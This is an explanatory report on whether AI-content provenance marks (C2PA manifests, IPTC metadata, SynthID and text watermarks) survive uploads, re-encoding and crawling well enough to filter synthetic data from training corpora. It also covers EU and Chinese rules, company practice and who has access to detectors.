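# Do the marks on AI-generated content survive distribution well enough to filter training data?

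## What marks do AI companies put on content, and how would a training-data filter use them?

Google, OpenAI and other companies mark some of the content their AI systems produce. A provenance mark is any machine-readable sign, attached to a file or embedded in the content itself, that an AI system made or altered the content. Companies add these marks mainly so that people can find out where a picture, recording or passage of text came from.

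Developers who want less synthetic material in their training data could check every item for these marks and drop the marked ones. A language model or image generator first trains on a pretraining corpus, a very large collection of text or images gathered mostly from the web, and part of the web is now the output of earlier models. Repeated training on such output can cause model collapse, a loss of quality and diversity. A filter based on marks would not have to guess from style or appearance. In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) call classifiers that do guess generally less reliable, though they build watermarks at Google DeepMind and have a commercial interest in them.

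### The kinds of mark

Metadata is information stored in a file beside the content, such as the date of a photograph. The main signed form is Content Credentials, an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Software that follows the standard gives each file a signed block called a manifest. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) describes assertions, which are individual statements about the file, and a claim that gathers them together. The signer signs the claim with a private key, so any later tampering can be detected.

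For an unedited picture from a generator, one assertion records a "created" action with the time, the tool's name and version, and a field called digitalSourceType. The value trainedAlgorithmicMedia means that a trained model made the whole picture without existing media as its main input. Other values cover a photograph that a model has retouched and a composite with at least one generated element. A filter would need little more than this field, although its builder would have to decide whether a retouched photograph counts as synthetic.

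The manifest also contains a hash, a short string computed from the file's bytes that changes if those bytes change. The C2PA (2026) technical specification calls this a hard binding and requires a value that matches only that file, not copies derived from it. A smaller version of the picture therefore fails the check, even if someone copies the manifest over. The specification also allows soft bindings. A soft binding is a watermark, or a fingerprint computed from what the picture looks like. If a file loses its manifest, software can use the soft binding to find a stored copy, but only if someone keeps such copies and lets the corpus builder search them.

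Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found that the standard does not meet its own security goals. Signers can leave some bytes outside the hash, and certificates expire. An image from an Arizona state pilot validated in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. These faults matter more to a newsroom than to someone filtering training data. A filter that only needs to discard AI pictures can use the digitalSourceType value even if the manifest no longer validates, and if that value is false, the dataset loses one picture.

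Manifests work poorly with text. In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) describe signed metadata as workable only in structured formats such as PDF and Office documents. However, the C2PA specification now includes methods for attaching manifests to web pages and plain text, using invisible characters in the text, a comment block, or a script or link tag in the page's HTML. A software package, *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, covers these methods.

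Unsigned metadata is simpler. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, maintains the "Digital Source Type" vocabulary that C2PA borrowed. IPTC recommends that image generators write trainedAlgorithmicMedia into a file's XMP packet, a standard slot for descriptive metadata. Midjourney and Shutterstock agreed to do so in 2023, according to IPTC's *Midjourney and Shutterstock AI sign up*, and Google planned to read the field and show a signal in its search results. Anyone can read the field, but they can also change or delete it because no signature protects it.

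A watermark is a hidden signal in the content itself, which a matching detector can find. The best-known family is Google DeepMind's SynthID. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it covers images, video, audio and text, and that OpenAI and ElevenLabs have also adopted it. In the image version that Gowal and colleagues describe, a neural network called the encoder slightly changes the pixels of a finished picture, and another network, the decoder, looks for the change. Training rewards correct detection, including in deliberately distorted pictures, and limits how visibly the marked picture may differ from the original.

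Making a mark fainter makes it harder to find in a damaged copy, and so does lengthening its payload, the hidden message that can identify a particular model or customer. Some pictures, such as logos in flat colours, leave so little room for an invisible change that DeepMind does not mark them. A training-data filter has an easier job than a forensic investigator because it only needs to detect a mark, not read its payload.

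A text watermark lies in the choice of words. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) presents SynthID-Text, which uses a secret key to steer the model's random choice among plausible next words. Anyone who holds the key can later score how closely a passage follows that steering, without running the model. The watermark is harder to detect in short passages and in passages where the model had almost no choice of words.

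### What a detector reports

A program that reads metadata either finds the field or does not. A watermark detector instead returns a score, and its operator picks a threshold above which the score counts as a mark. The true positive rate is the share of marked items that the detector reports as marked. The false positive rate is the share of unmarked items that it wrongly reports as marked. Write *s* for the score, κ for the threshold, *f(x)* for a picture after marking, τ for whatever has happened to it since, and *y* for a picture that never had a mark. Then:

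TPR = P[*s*(τ(*f(x)*)) > κ]

FPR = P[*s*(*y*) > κ]

Raising κ lowers both rates, so a true positive rate is informative only alongside the false positive rate at which it was measured. The true positive rate also depends on τ. The same detector can do very well on untouched files and badly on copies that have passed through several websites, and a corpus contains such copies.

A corpus filter needs a very low false positive rate because it checks so many items. Among ten billion unmarked documents, a 1% rate would wrongly remove a hundred million, and a 0.1% rate would remove ten million. Gowal and colleagues compare watermarking systems at a false positive rate of 0.1%. They also describe a detector that can abstain when an image resembles neither the marked nor the unmarked examples in a calibration set. The corpus builder must then decide whether to keep those images.

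Finding no mark is weak evidence that an item is human work, because the item may come from a model whose owner adds no marks or may have lost its mark during distribution.

### From the web to a training corpus

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a process for filtering web pages in which the developers did not check for provenance marks at any step. They began with 104 snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Extraction software pulled the readable text from each page's HTML and discarded the code. Rules about spam, length, symbols, repetition and language then cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion, and deduplication cut those to 9.7 billion. Small classifiers sorted the remaining documents by topic and quality, and the developers drew their training mix from them, favouring higher-quality text.

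Extraction does the most damage to metadata, because the software discards script and link tags along with any manifest in them. *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual corpus, starts from the same kind of archive file and also keeps only the extracted text. A comparison in *CORTEX* (2026) lists FineWeb, DCLM, C4 and Nemotron-CC, four well-known pipelines for web text, as extracting no page metadata. A watermark in word choices survives this stage because the software keeps the words. Invisible characters are also part of the text, but they may be lost if some step cleans up unusual characters.

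The builder may not control text extraction. The *Olmo 3* developers, for example, reused DCLM's already extracted text wherever they could, and anyone who starts from such a collection does not have the original HTML.

Deduplication can affect whether a filter finds a mark. *Olmo 3* kept the copy with the latest crawl date from each cluster of near-identical documents. For a widely reposted article, that copy may well be a repost, with whatever edits the reposter made. Checking every copy before deduplication would let a builder remove the whole cluster if any copy still had a mark. After deduplication, the builder can check only the copy that was kept.

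When someone posts a generated image, the website makes its own versions in various sizes, and a crawler records the address of one of them with a caption. Large image datasets are often lists of these addresses, so each developer who uses one downloads the files again. Beaumont's *img2dataset* (2021), a widely used download tool, can check each file against the hash that the dataset's makers recorded, but its documentation warns that some good images fail this check because websites have slightly changed them.

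The tool then changes the pictures again. By default, it shrinks each one to fit a square of 256 by 256 pixels, fills the rest with a white border and saves the result as a new JPEG. It also saves a record of each picture's address, caption, original dimensions, original file hash and EXIF data (mostly camera information). The record, as documented, has no field for a C2PA manifest or for the XMP packet, where IPTC specifies the Digital Source Type should go. With these settings, both are lost even if the website delivered the file untouched. A pixel watermark might survive the shrinking.

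The corpus builder's own processing is thus the last step a mark has to survive, and the only one the builder controls. A builder can read the metadata and run a watermark decoder on the original file before shrinking it. *img2dataset* has a setting that leaves files unchanged, but at about 1,350 images a second, its documentation puts the disk load at up to 130 megabytes a second without resizing, against 30 with it. Checking early also means checking items that later steps would have discarded. Gowal and colleagues expect decoders to run orders of magnitude more often than encoders, partly because of web scraping and the creation of training data, and they consider the decoder's speed a likely bottleneck.

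### How much a filter can catch

A filter based on marks removes a synthetic item only if somebody marked it, the mark survived, and the builder can read it. Each condition corresponds to a share:

recall = coverage × survival rate × access

Coverage is the share of synthetic items that carry a mark when an AI system makes them. The survival rate is the share of marked items whose mark a suitable detector can still find in the copy the builder collects. This is the true positive rate from above, with τ standing for everything that happens to an item between publication and the corpus. Access is the share of surviving marks that a given builder is able and allowed to check. Recall is the share of all synthetic items that the filter removes.

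Suppose, with invented figures, that companies mark 60% of synthetic pictures, that half of the marks survive, and that the builder can read half of the survivors. The filter then removes 15% of the synthetic pictures. Its recall can never exceed the smallest of the three shares, so even a watermark that almost always survives helps little if few generators apply it or if its owner keeps the detector private.

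Whether a filter can detect a mark depends on the kind of mark and on who builds the filter. Any program can read C2PA and IPTC metadata because the formats are published. For watermarks, Young and colleagues distinguish private detectors, which a company keeps to a small group such as its own employees, from restricted ones, which it licenses to chosen partners, and public ones, which anybody can use. Google can search its own corpus for SynthID marks, but a university group that downloads the same pictures may have no way to do so. Recall for a given watermark therefore differs from one builder to another.

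The multiplication is exact when each share is measured on the items that met the previous conditions. Published figures seldom meet this requirement, since one team may measure coverage for popular image generators while another measures survival on photographs in a laboratory. Multiplying such numbers gives an estimate, and a poor one if the items that companies mark most often are also the ones that people edit most. An item with both a manifest and a watermark gives the filter two chances to detect it, so checking for both marks gives recall at least as high as checking for only the better one.

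### Labels and marks

Provenance marks are part of the file itself, unlike the "AI-generated" labels that platforms show beside posts. According to IPTC, Pinterest may label a picture when it finds the IPTC field. This does not require Pinterest to keep the field in the copy it serves to visitors. A picture can also keep its watermark on a platform that has no decoder and shows no label.

As Young and colleagues summarise it, California's AI Transparency Act will require large platforms from January 2027 to detect provenance data that follows recognised standards, retain it as far as is technically feasible, and show users the information it contains. These are separate duties, so a platform could display the information well but do badly at retaining the data.

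A training-data filter can use only the marks in the file itself, because an image downloader fetches the picture from its address without the surrounding interface, where platforms display their labels. Audits of platforms often count those labels, which anyone with an account can do. Testing whether marks survive requires downloading the served copy, inspecting its metadata and, for a watermark, getting access to the decoder. If a platform labels one test image in three, the files it serves may still contain all of their marks or none of them.

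## Which AI output is marked today, and who can check the marks?

Outside China, companies marked AI output mostly by choice until August 2026, and they marked pictures more often than text. European law has since made marking compulsory, but much synthetic material is still outside the rules. The companies that add the marks also control most of the detectors.

### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies that offer generative AI systems in the EU to mark the audio, images, video and text those systems produce in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect that the content was artificially generated or manipulated. The European Commission expects the marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, given the cost and the limits of each type of content.

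Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That grace period is over, so the duty now applies to both old and new systems.

The law firm Cobalt notes that companies need not mark material that entered circulation before 2 August, although the Commission recommends doing so where feasible. A company could attach metadata to pictures it still stores, but not to copies that other people have posted. It can do even less for text, because a watermark in word choices has to be added as the model writes.

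Some new output is exempt too. The Commission's guidelines exclude source code, messages between machines, and short outputs such as image captions and data labels, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The exemptions for code and captions matter to people who build training data, because developers train language models on large amounts of code and image generators on pictures paired with captions. A model may have written the code or the captions, and European law does not require a mark on either.

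Article 50(2) does not prescribe a marking technique. The details are in the voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in June 2026. Companies that sign the Code can rely on its measures to show compliance with the law. Others must justify their own methods to national authorities and may receive more requests for information, as the Commission explains in *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*.

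The Code calls for digitally signed, timestamped metadata and a watermark that people cannot perceive. The law firm Freshfields describes fingerprinting and internal logs as optional. Providers must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words (a token is a word or part of one), but may leave shorter passages unmarked. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, defended the threshold by arguing that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts. Most product reviews, comments and social media posts are shorter than 150 words, so AI-generated ones could go unmarked.

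About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July, and the European Commission listed 266 by 18 November. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and the image company Black Forest Labs. xAI, Midjourney, Stability AI, Nvidia, DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed that section. The list is a poor guide to which output is marked. Nvidia uses SynthID without having signed, Midjourney agreed in 2023 to add IPTC metadata, and a signature does not show how much of a company's output is marked.

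China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. They require both a label that users can notice and an "implicit" label in the file's metadata. The implicit label identifies the content as synthetic and gives the provider's name or code and a reference number for the item. The Measures encourage watermarks but do not require them. As with other metadata, any corpus builder can read the implicit label, but it is easy to lose. Text copied out of a chat window has no file to hold the label.

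### What each company marks

Anthropic watermarks Claude's text worldwide. It told users that it could not reliably limit the change to the EU, according to Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026). *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (Simons, 2026) reports that the method builds on Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. Anthropic applies the watermark at the model level, so it appears in text from the chat apps, Claude Code and the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own products. It also appears in text from Claude on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Claude also attaches a C2PA manifest to supported files it creates, such as PNGs and JPEGs.

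Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that support marking, from Claude Opus 3 to the current Fable 5.2. Text from six of them (Opus 3, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5) may not reliably have the watermark if the user changes the temperature, top_p or top_k, which control how freely the model chooses among possible next words. Anthropic does not explain why, but a watermark that works by steering random choices is harder to embed when a setting removes most of those choices. Ordinary chat app users never change these settings, but developers who generate text in bulk sometimes do, and their output may be more likely to end up on web pages.

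Claude's watermark can also appear in text that people wrote themselves and asked Claude to proofread, translate or summarise. Stan (2026), in *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one*, points out that European law exempts grammar correction, but a watermark in the model does not distinguish a corrected essay from a new one. A training-data filter would therefore remove some essays that people wrote and Claude only corrected. These losses would not appear in the detector's false positive rate, because the detector would have correctly found the mark.

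OpenAI has taken a narrower approach to text. In October 2026 it announced textGrain, a watermark that also adds a statistical pattern to word choices. OpenAI planned to introduce it over the following weeks for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU, on every subscription plan, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. API customers anywhere in the world can switch it on for certain models, but it is off by default. The announcement did not name those models or give the criteria for eligible output. OpenAI justifies the gradual start in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* by calling text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

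This leaves large gaps for a corpus builder. A blog post that an American writes with ChatGPT has no watermark. Someone who uses the API to fill thousands of web pages has little reason to turn on a feature that makes them easier to recognise, and these pages are among those a filter most needs to catch.

OpenAI marks pictures much more consistently. It began attaching C2PA manifests to images in 2024, starting with those from DALL·E 3. In May 2026 it added SynthID to images from ChatGPT, Codex and the API (*Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). Supported audio has had SynthID since 31 July. OpenAI warns in its help pages that coverage varies with the product, model, file type, export method and creation date.

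Google has used SynthID on Gemini's text since 2024, according to Every, which makes Gemini the main exception to the rule that older AI text has no mark. Google marks pictures on a far larger scale. As of October 2026, it counted 180 billion images and videos with SynthID watermarks, including content from partners, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). In May the count was more than 100 billion, according to Rijo's *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (2026), so it grew by roughly half a billion items a day.

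The count of 180 billion does not show what share of synthetic pictures is marked, because that depends on the total number, including those from generators that add no marks. Many of the 180 billion have probably never left a user's phone or account, so they would not appear in a web crawl. Google's tools also watermark photographs that people have edited with AI, and a corpus builder might want to keep some of those.

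Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao also use SynthID. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that support for Apple's marks is on the way. Google, OpenAI and Apple together reach a very large share of the people who make pictures with AI, so a fairly high share of new images from the big consumer products should be marked. The share for new text is much lower, because ChatGPT's text is unmarked by default outside Europe.

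### What remains unmarked

Most of the synthetic text that people published before 2026 has no watermark. OpenAI released ChatGPT's text without one for almost four years after the product appeared in November 2022, and Anthropic began watermarking its text only in August 2026. The 104 Common Crawl snapshots behind *Olmo 3* all predate both companies' text watermarks, so even a perfect detector would find no Claude or ChatGPT watermark in them. New snapshots will contain some marked text, but also the old pages that are still online.

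Open-weight models are another gap in marking, and a permanent one. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download a model and run it on their own computer. SynthID-Text works as a logits processor, which is code that adjusts the model's scores for possible next words just before it picks one. Google has published this code, and anyone running an open model can add it or leave it out. If they leave it out, nothing in the resulting text would show that they did.

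Christ, Gunn and colleagues point out that existing text watermarks are added during generation and depend on the model's parameters staying secret. They propose changing the parameters so that the watermark is part of the model people download. A detector would then need only the model's output. But developers would have to do this before release, so it cannot help with the many open models that people have already downloaded.

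Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI output. The Act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not extend to Article 50, so a company that offers an open model as a service in Europe has to mark the model's output. The guidelines that the European Commission (2026) adopted in July treat purely personal, non-professional use as outside the Act, so a person running the same model at home for such use would not have to.

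Even companies that mark their output don't mark all of it. Anthropic warns that some platforms, features and file types may not support every kind of mark, and OpenAI gives similar warnings for images and audio. These gaps are hard to measure because neither company publishes the share of its output that it marks.

### Who can run the detectors

The terms for checking a mark vary a great deal:

| Mark | Who can check for it | Automated checks on many files |
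| --- | --- | --- |
| C2PA manifests and IPTC fields | Anyone | Yes, on the builder's own computers |
| SynthID in images, video and audio from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao | Anyone who signs in to Google's portal | No, the terms forbid it |
| SynthID and C2PA in OpenAI's images, SynthID in its audio | Anyone, on OpenAI's website or through its API | Yes, up to a usage limit |
| Claude's text watermark | Organisations that Anthropic accepts for a private preview | Through an API, for those it accepts |
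| OpenAI's textGrain | Researchers and expert organisations that OpenAI approves | Case by case |

Metadata is the easy case, since a builder with the original files can check as many as its own computers can handle.

Google opened its SynthID Detector portal to the public in October 2026, after more than a year of limited testing. Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, describes it as a way to find out whether something seen online came from Google's AI or a partner's. A user uploads one file and learns whether the detector found a watermark. The portal accepts 20 file formats, none of them for text. Rijo reports that the terms set daily limits and ban bulk checking by software. Google says that people make about a million verification requests a day. Even if a corpus builder could make all of those requests, checking one billion images would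 take almost three years.

The portal therefore lets the public check for SynthID marks but does not give corpus builders a way to filter a dataset. A researcher can use it to check a small sample by hand and estimate how many marked images the dataset contains, which helps in deciding whether a filter would be worth having.

OpenAI's verification API comes closer. Since July 2026 developers have been able to send supported images and audio to OpenAI from their own software, and organisations can apply for more than the standard allowance. OpenAI's help page gives no figure for either limit. The API reports only signals from OpenAI's own tools, so a picture with Google's SynthID mark could come back with no signal found. A builder would also have to send OpenAI a copy of every file, which means a great deal of traffic for a collection of several hundred million pictures.

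Access to text detectors is much more restricted. Anthropic offers its detector to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. It also offers it to some businesses that must check marks on their own Claude output to comply with the Act, and says it plans to widen access. OpenAI reviews applications for the textGrain detector case by case and has kept the tool off the public web, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. In their terms, neither company mentions rival AI developers or people who want to clean a training corpus.

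The restrictions partly follow the Code of Practice. According to the law firm PLMJ, the Code reserves less reliable tools, including watermark detection in free-form text, for specialists. This makes sense when a teacher might use a detector to accuse a student of cheating. A mistake does much less harm when a filter drops one web page among billions, but the access rules do not treat that use separately.

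Publishing a watermark's code is not enough to let outsiders check for it, because a detector also needs the secret key that the company used when it generated the text. Google has released the code for SynthID-Text, and OpenAI plans to release textGrain as open source, but neither can be checked without the key. Every's explainer gives the example of a made-up paragraph with eight places where more than one word would fit. Seven of the eight words match the key in the watermarked version, and four match by chance in an ordinary version. Someone with a different key would expect about four matches in either version and could not tell them apart. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, notes that the laboratories closely guard both detectors and keys.

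Access to the marks on pictures may improve. The Code's interoperability measure lets signatories publish a specification that others can implement, or offer free detection software or a free online service. IPTC expects this to let outside developers build automated checks that work even when a picture has lost its metadata. At the time of its June 2026 analysis, fact-checkers had to upload pictures by hand to each provider's system. A free online service would still be too slow for a large corpus if it had limits like those of Google's portal. Detection software that corpus builders could run themselves would help much more.

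### Screening for one's own marks

The present arrangement favours large laboratories because each can check for its own marks. Google operates a detector that finds SynthID in pictures from four companies, and the portal's terms don't prohibit Google from running it over its own web crawl before training an image model. Google can also look for Gemini's text watermark, since it holds the key. OpenAI can look for textGrain and for the marks on its own images, and Anthropic can look for Claude's text.

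The advantage is smaller for text than for pictures, because the text marks do not share a detector. Suppose a corpus contains equal amounts of marked text from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Each of the three companies could detect the marks on its own third, but would need an agreement with the other two to check the rest. Without such agreements, access in the recall formula would be one third for each of them, before any loss from editing, and zero for a company with none of the three detectors.

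Independent dataset builders can check metadata freely but often won't find any. Their only other option is OpenAI's API, which covers images from one company. Most people who publish open datasets are independent builders, so developers who rely on those datasets inherit whatever synthetic material the builders could not detect.

A university or a nonprofit such as the Allen Institute for AI might get access to the detectors by applying to Anthropic as an independent researcher or an educational organisation, and to OpenAI as an expert organisation. It could then screen a public corpus once and release the filtered version, so that every developer who used it would benefit without needing access to the detectors. The companies would have to approve the project, allow checks on billions of documents, which is far more than a newsroom or a regulator needs, and let the group publish the results.

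## Does provenance metadata survive uploads, screenshots and file conversion?

Provenance metadata survives exact copying but little else. A picture keeps its C2PA manifest and IPTC field when someone copies the original file or a website serves that file unchanged. A screenshot has neither, and software that resizes or converts a picture drops both unless programmed to copy them. Large social platforms process most uploads with such software.

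### How a file loses its manifest

A JPEG or PNG file stores the compressed picture and its metadata in separate parts. To display or edit the picture, a program decompresses it into a grid of pixels. The grid contains no metadata, so a newly saved file will have metadata only if the program adds it separately.

Suppose someone uploads an original ChatGPT image, with its manifest intact, to a social platform. The platform's software decompresses the image, resizes it for phone screens, compresses it again (perhaps in a different format) and writes a new file. It does the same for larger screens and previews. None of these new files has the original metadata unless the software also copies it over.

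Copying the manifest to the smaller file preserves its information, but validation software will report that the file has changed since signing. The software cannot distinguish harmless resizing from a face swap. A training-data filter can still read the digitalSourceType field.

Platforms also have a reason to delete metadata on purpose. A phone photograph can contain the coordinates of where someone took it, and the simplest way to avoid publishing a user's home address is to remove all metadata from every upload.

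A screenshot loses provenance metadata even if the platform preserves every manifest, because the operating system saves the pixels on the display as a new picture without opening the original file. Photographing a screen also loses the original metadata, but some cameras now sign their pictures. AI Frontiers' *AI content must now carry a label* points out that such a camera will correctly record that it captured the image, even if the image is a deepfake on a monitor. A filter that accepted the camera's manifest as proof of a real photograph would keep the synthetic picture.

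What a filter can read depends on how somebody made the copy:

| How the copy came about | C2PA manifest | IPTC field |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone copies the file unchanged | Present and valid | Present |
| Software re-encodes the picture and copies the metadata | Present, but the hash no longer matches | Present |
| Software re-encodes the picture and signs a new manifest | Valid, and can include the old manifest | Present if the software copies it |
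| Software re-encodes the picture and does nothing about metadata | Gone | Gone |
| Someone takes a screenshot | Gone | Gone |

Under the C2PA standard, each program that changes a file is supposed to sign a new manifest. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* describes the standard's aim as a continuing chain of metadata that travels with the content. Young and colleagues suggest that platforms explore adding manifests when they transform an upload. Platforms would then have to sign every size and format they make of every picture, which is much more work than deleting the metadata.

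### What social platforms do with uploads

For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Washington Post reporters used a video from Sora, OpenAI's video app. They confirmed that the file had a manifest naming OpenAI as the issuer and recording the use of generative AI, then posted the clip to eight large platforms with the default settings for a new post. No platform kept the manifest or gave users a way to see it. Only YouTube disclosed that the clip was not real, in a description that viewers had to click to read.

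One video is a small sample, but a platform's software presumably treats most videos alike, so ten more Sora clips would probably have fared no better. Extending the result to pictures is riskier because they may go through different software, and platforms may have changed their handling since October 2025. Google, Meta and Microsoft all own platforms and sit on C2PA's steering committee, and a Google spokesperson told The Washington Post that adoption would take time.

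The other tests measured whether platforms labelled AI content. Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks in 2025. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. The only AI videos TikTok labelled were those made with its own in-app tool, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

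For its second audit, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. Every platform except Instagram had improved. The standards body IPTC then worked out from the results which metadata each platform was reading. Meta's generator writes the Digital Source Type field into the file's ordinary metadata, while OpenAI and Google put the same value inside a C2PA manifest, so a platform that checks only one place will miss the value in files from some generators.

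| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | Metadata it appears to read | Whose content it recognised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LinkedIn | 67% | C2PA only | All of Google's and OpenAI's |
| Pinterest | 67% | The IPTC field and simpler C2PA manifests | OpenAI's and Meta's |
| YouTube | About 50% | C2PA only | All of OpenAI's, and some of the rest |
| TikTok | About a third | Not the IPTC field | Not Meta's |
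| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | The IPTC field only | Some of Meta's |

LinkedIn and Pinterest probably tied at 67% because each recognised two of the three generators. If a third of the test items came from each company, LinkedIn missed the items from Meta and Pinterest missed those from Google. On the same assumption, Instagram labelled fewer than half of the pictures from the generator of its parent company, Meta, and YouTube missed about half of the items from its owner, Google.

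These percentages therefore depend heavily on the choice of generators. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube would each have scored 100% with OpenAI's files alone, and LinkedIn would have scored zero with Meta's alone. Results can differ even between two C2PA generators, because Google and OpenAI use different versions of the specification and Pinterest's software could read only OpenAI's simpler manifests. IPTC recommends that every generator write the value in both places. A corpus builder can work around the problem by checking both places with software that can read all the current versions.

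Indicator measured labels, which give only indirect evidence about the files that a crawler downloads. The YouTube clip in the Post's test had a disclosure but no manifest. Andy Parsons, who is responsible for content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it internally without displaying it, so a missing label does not show that a file had no C2PA data.

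The audits are more useful for finding out where the loss happens. If LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI, the manifests were very likely still in the files when they reached the platforms, so any later loss must happen in the platforms' own software. But Indicator found that the device used for uploading also affected whether an item got a label, so some files may lose their metadata before they reach the platform.

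A platform's owner is therefore much better placed than an outside crawler to use this metadata. Google, Meta and Microsoft receive the files as users upload them. If they train models on those posts, they can filter by the metadata as long as they check it before their software discards it and record the result.

Rubinlake's *Digital Provenance*, a consultancy's overview, reports that AI Identifiers tried nine major platforms in June 2026 and only three accepted C2PA-signed files automatically. File-transfer limits, moderation procedures and old publishing systems that strip metadata caused problems at the other six. A platform that accepts a signed file may still serve an unsigned copy, so fewer than three could be preserving manifests.

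Rubinlake also cites a RAND commentary, *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*, as a warning against expecting too much of provenance systems in security work. Filtering training data is less demanding, but it still requires the metadata to be in the file.

A proper measurement of the survival rate would repeat the Post's test on a larger scale. Testers would upload several hundred marked pictures and videos from different generators, using both phones and computers, and then download the public copies from the addresses a crawler would use. For each copy they would record whether the manifest was present and valid, and whether the IPTC field was still there. Indicator's test posts would have suited this well, but its published findings are about labels.

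### Manifests on ordinary websites

Much of a web crawl comes from sites that are not social platforms, and a small site may well serve the exact file its editor uploaded. IPTC's Metawatch project downloads images from websites, most of them news sites, and checks each for a manifest. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that 15 of the 6,845 images checked by 1 July 2026 (0.22%) had one. Four of the 15 were on IPTC's own site.

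Thirteen of the 15 manifests were valid. One had an expired certificate, and in another the hash no longer matched the image. IPTC attributes such mismatches mainly to content delivery networks, which store copies of a site's files near its visitors and often recompress them. The image with the mismatched hash still had its manifest, so a filter could have read all 15.

OpenAI had signed six of the 15 images, IPTC four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two. Metawatch does not yet read the statements inside a manifest, so the Adobe and Canva images may be ordinary photographs that somebody edited. A filter that dropped every picture with a manifest would lose any such photographs, along with pictures from cameras that sign their output. To avoid this, a filter has to check the digitalSourceType value.

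Eight sites accounted for all 15 images. Apart from IPTC's own, they included small news outlets in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan, Mauritania and Chad, with two images each. Big Western news organisations are missing from the list, although some helped to found the coalition. Small outlets may use more generated pictures, or their publishing software may be simple enough to leave files unaltered, but the sample is too small to tell. The count rose from four images in May to 15 in mid-June and then stayed there, which is also weak evidence of a trend, since adding one or two sites to the crawl could account for the jump.

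Metawatch looks at the right files, the ones that a crawler actually receives. But it measures presence, and presence mixes two things together:

share of images with a manifest now = share that had one originally × survival rate

About 0.22% of these images still have a manifest, but the share that originally had one is unknown. If it was 0.5%, then 44% of the manifests survived. If it was 10%, only about 2% did. Metawatch's crawler cannot distinguish an image that lost its manifest from one that never had any, so measuring the survival rate requires a test that starts with marked files.

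### Matching a picture with a stored manifest

A lost manifest can be recovered if a soft binding links the picture to a stored copy. When the soft binding is a watermark, the generator saves the signed manifest in a database called a manifest store and hides an identification number for that record in the pixels. Software that finds no manifest in the file then reads the number, looks up the record and compares the hash in the record with the file.

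A fingerprint of the picture's general appearance can do the same job without changing the picture. The company saves the fingerprint of each picture it generates, and a checker later computes the fingerprint of a copy and searches the saved fingerprints for a close match. Shrinking a picture or converting it to another format usually leaves the fingerprint much the same.

Young and colleagues examined what happens when a generator uses a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint together. The file might have a manifest with a matching hash, a manifest with the wrong hash, or no manifest. The watermark and fingerprint lookups can each end in five ways, which include finding a stored manifest with the wrong hash and finding no stored manifest. They identified 60 combinations of these outcomes and sorted them by how much confidence each would justify.

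Twenty of the 60 justified high confidence. In each of these, either the file had its own valid manifest or its watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched the file. A fingerprint match was never enough without one of these. The analysis assumes that the generator creates and signs its pictures on secure online servers, where users cannot interfere.

Both situations require an exact hash match, so the high-confidence lookup helps when a file has lost its manifest but is otherwise unchanged. If a social platform has resized the picture, the watermark may still lead to the right record, but the hashes differ and the result counts as low confidence. Young and colleagues would reserve such results for forensic investigators because the general public may put too much trust in them.

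They conclude that generators should link signed metadata with a watermark where possible. In their comparison of methods, this combination withstands removal by platforms, unlike a manifest alone, but still fails against deliberate removal. They rule out fingerprinting for high-confidence results because of its errors and the cost of running it at scale, but consider it useful for manual investigation. Microsoft helped found C2PA and has an interest in its success, but this assessment of what a manifest can do alone is unfavorable.

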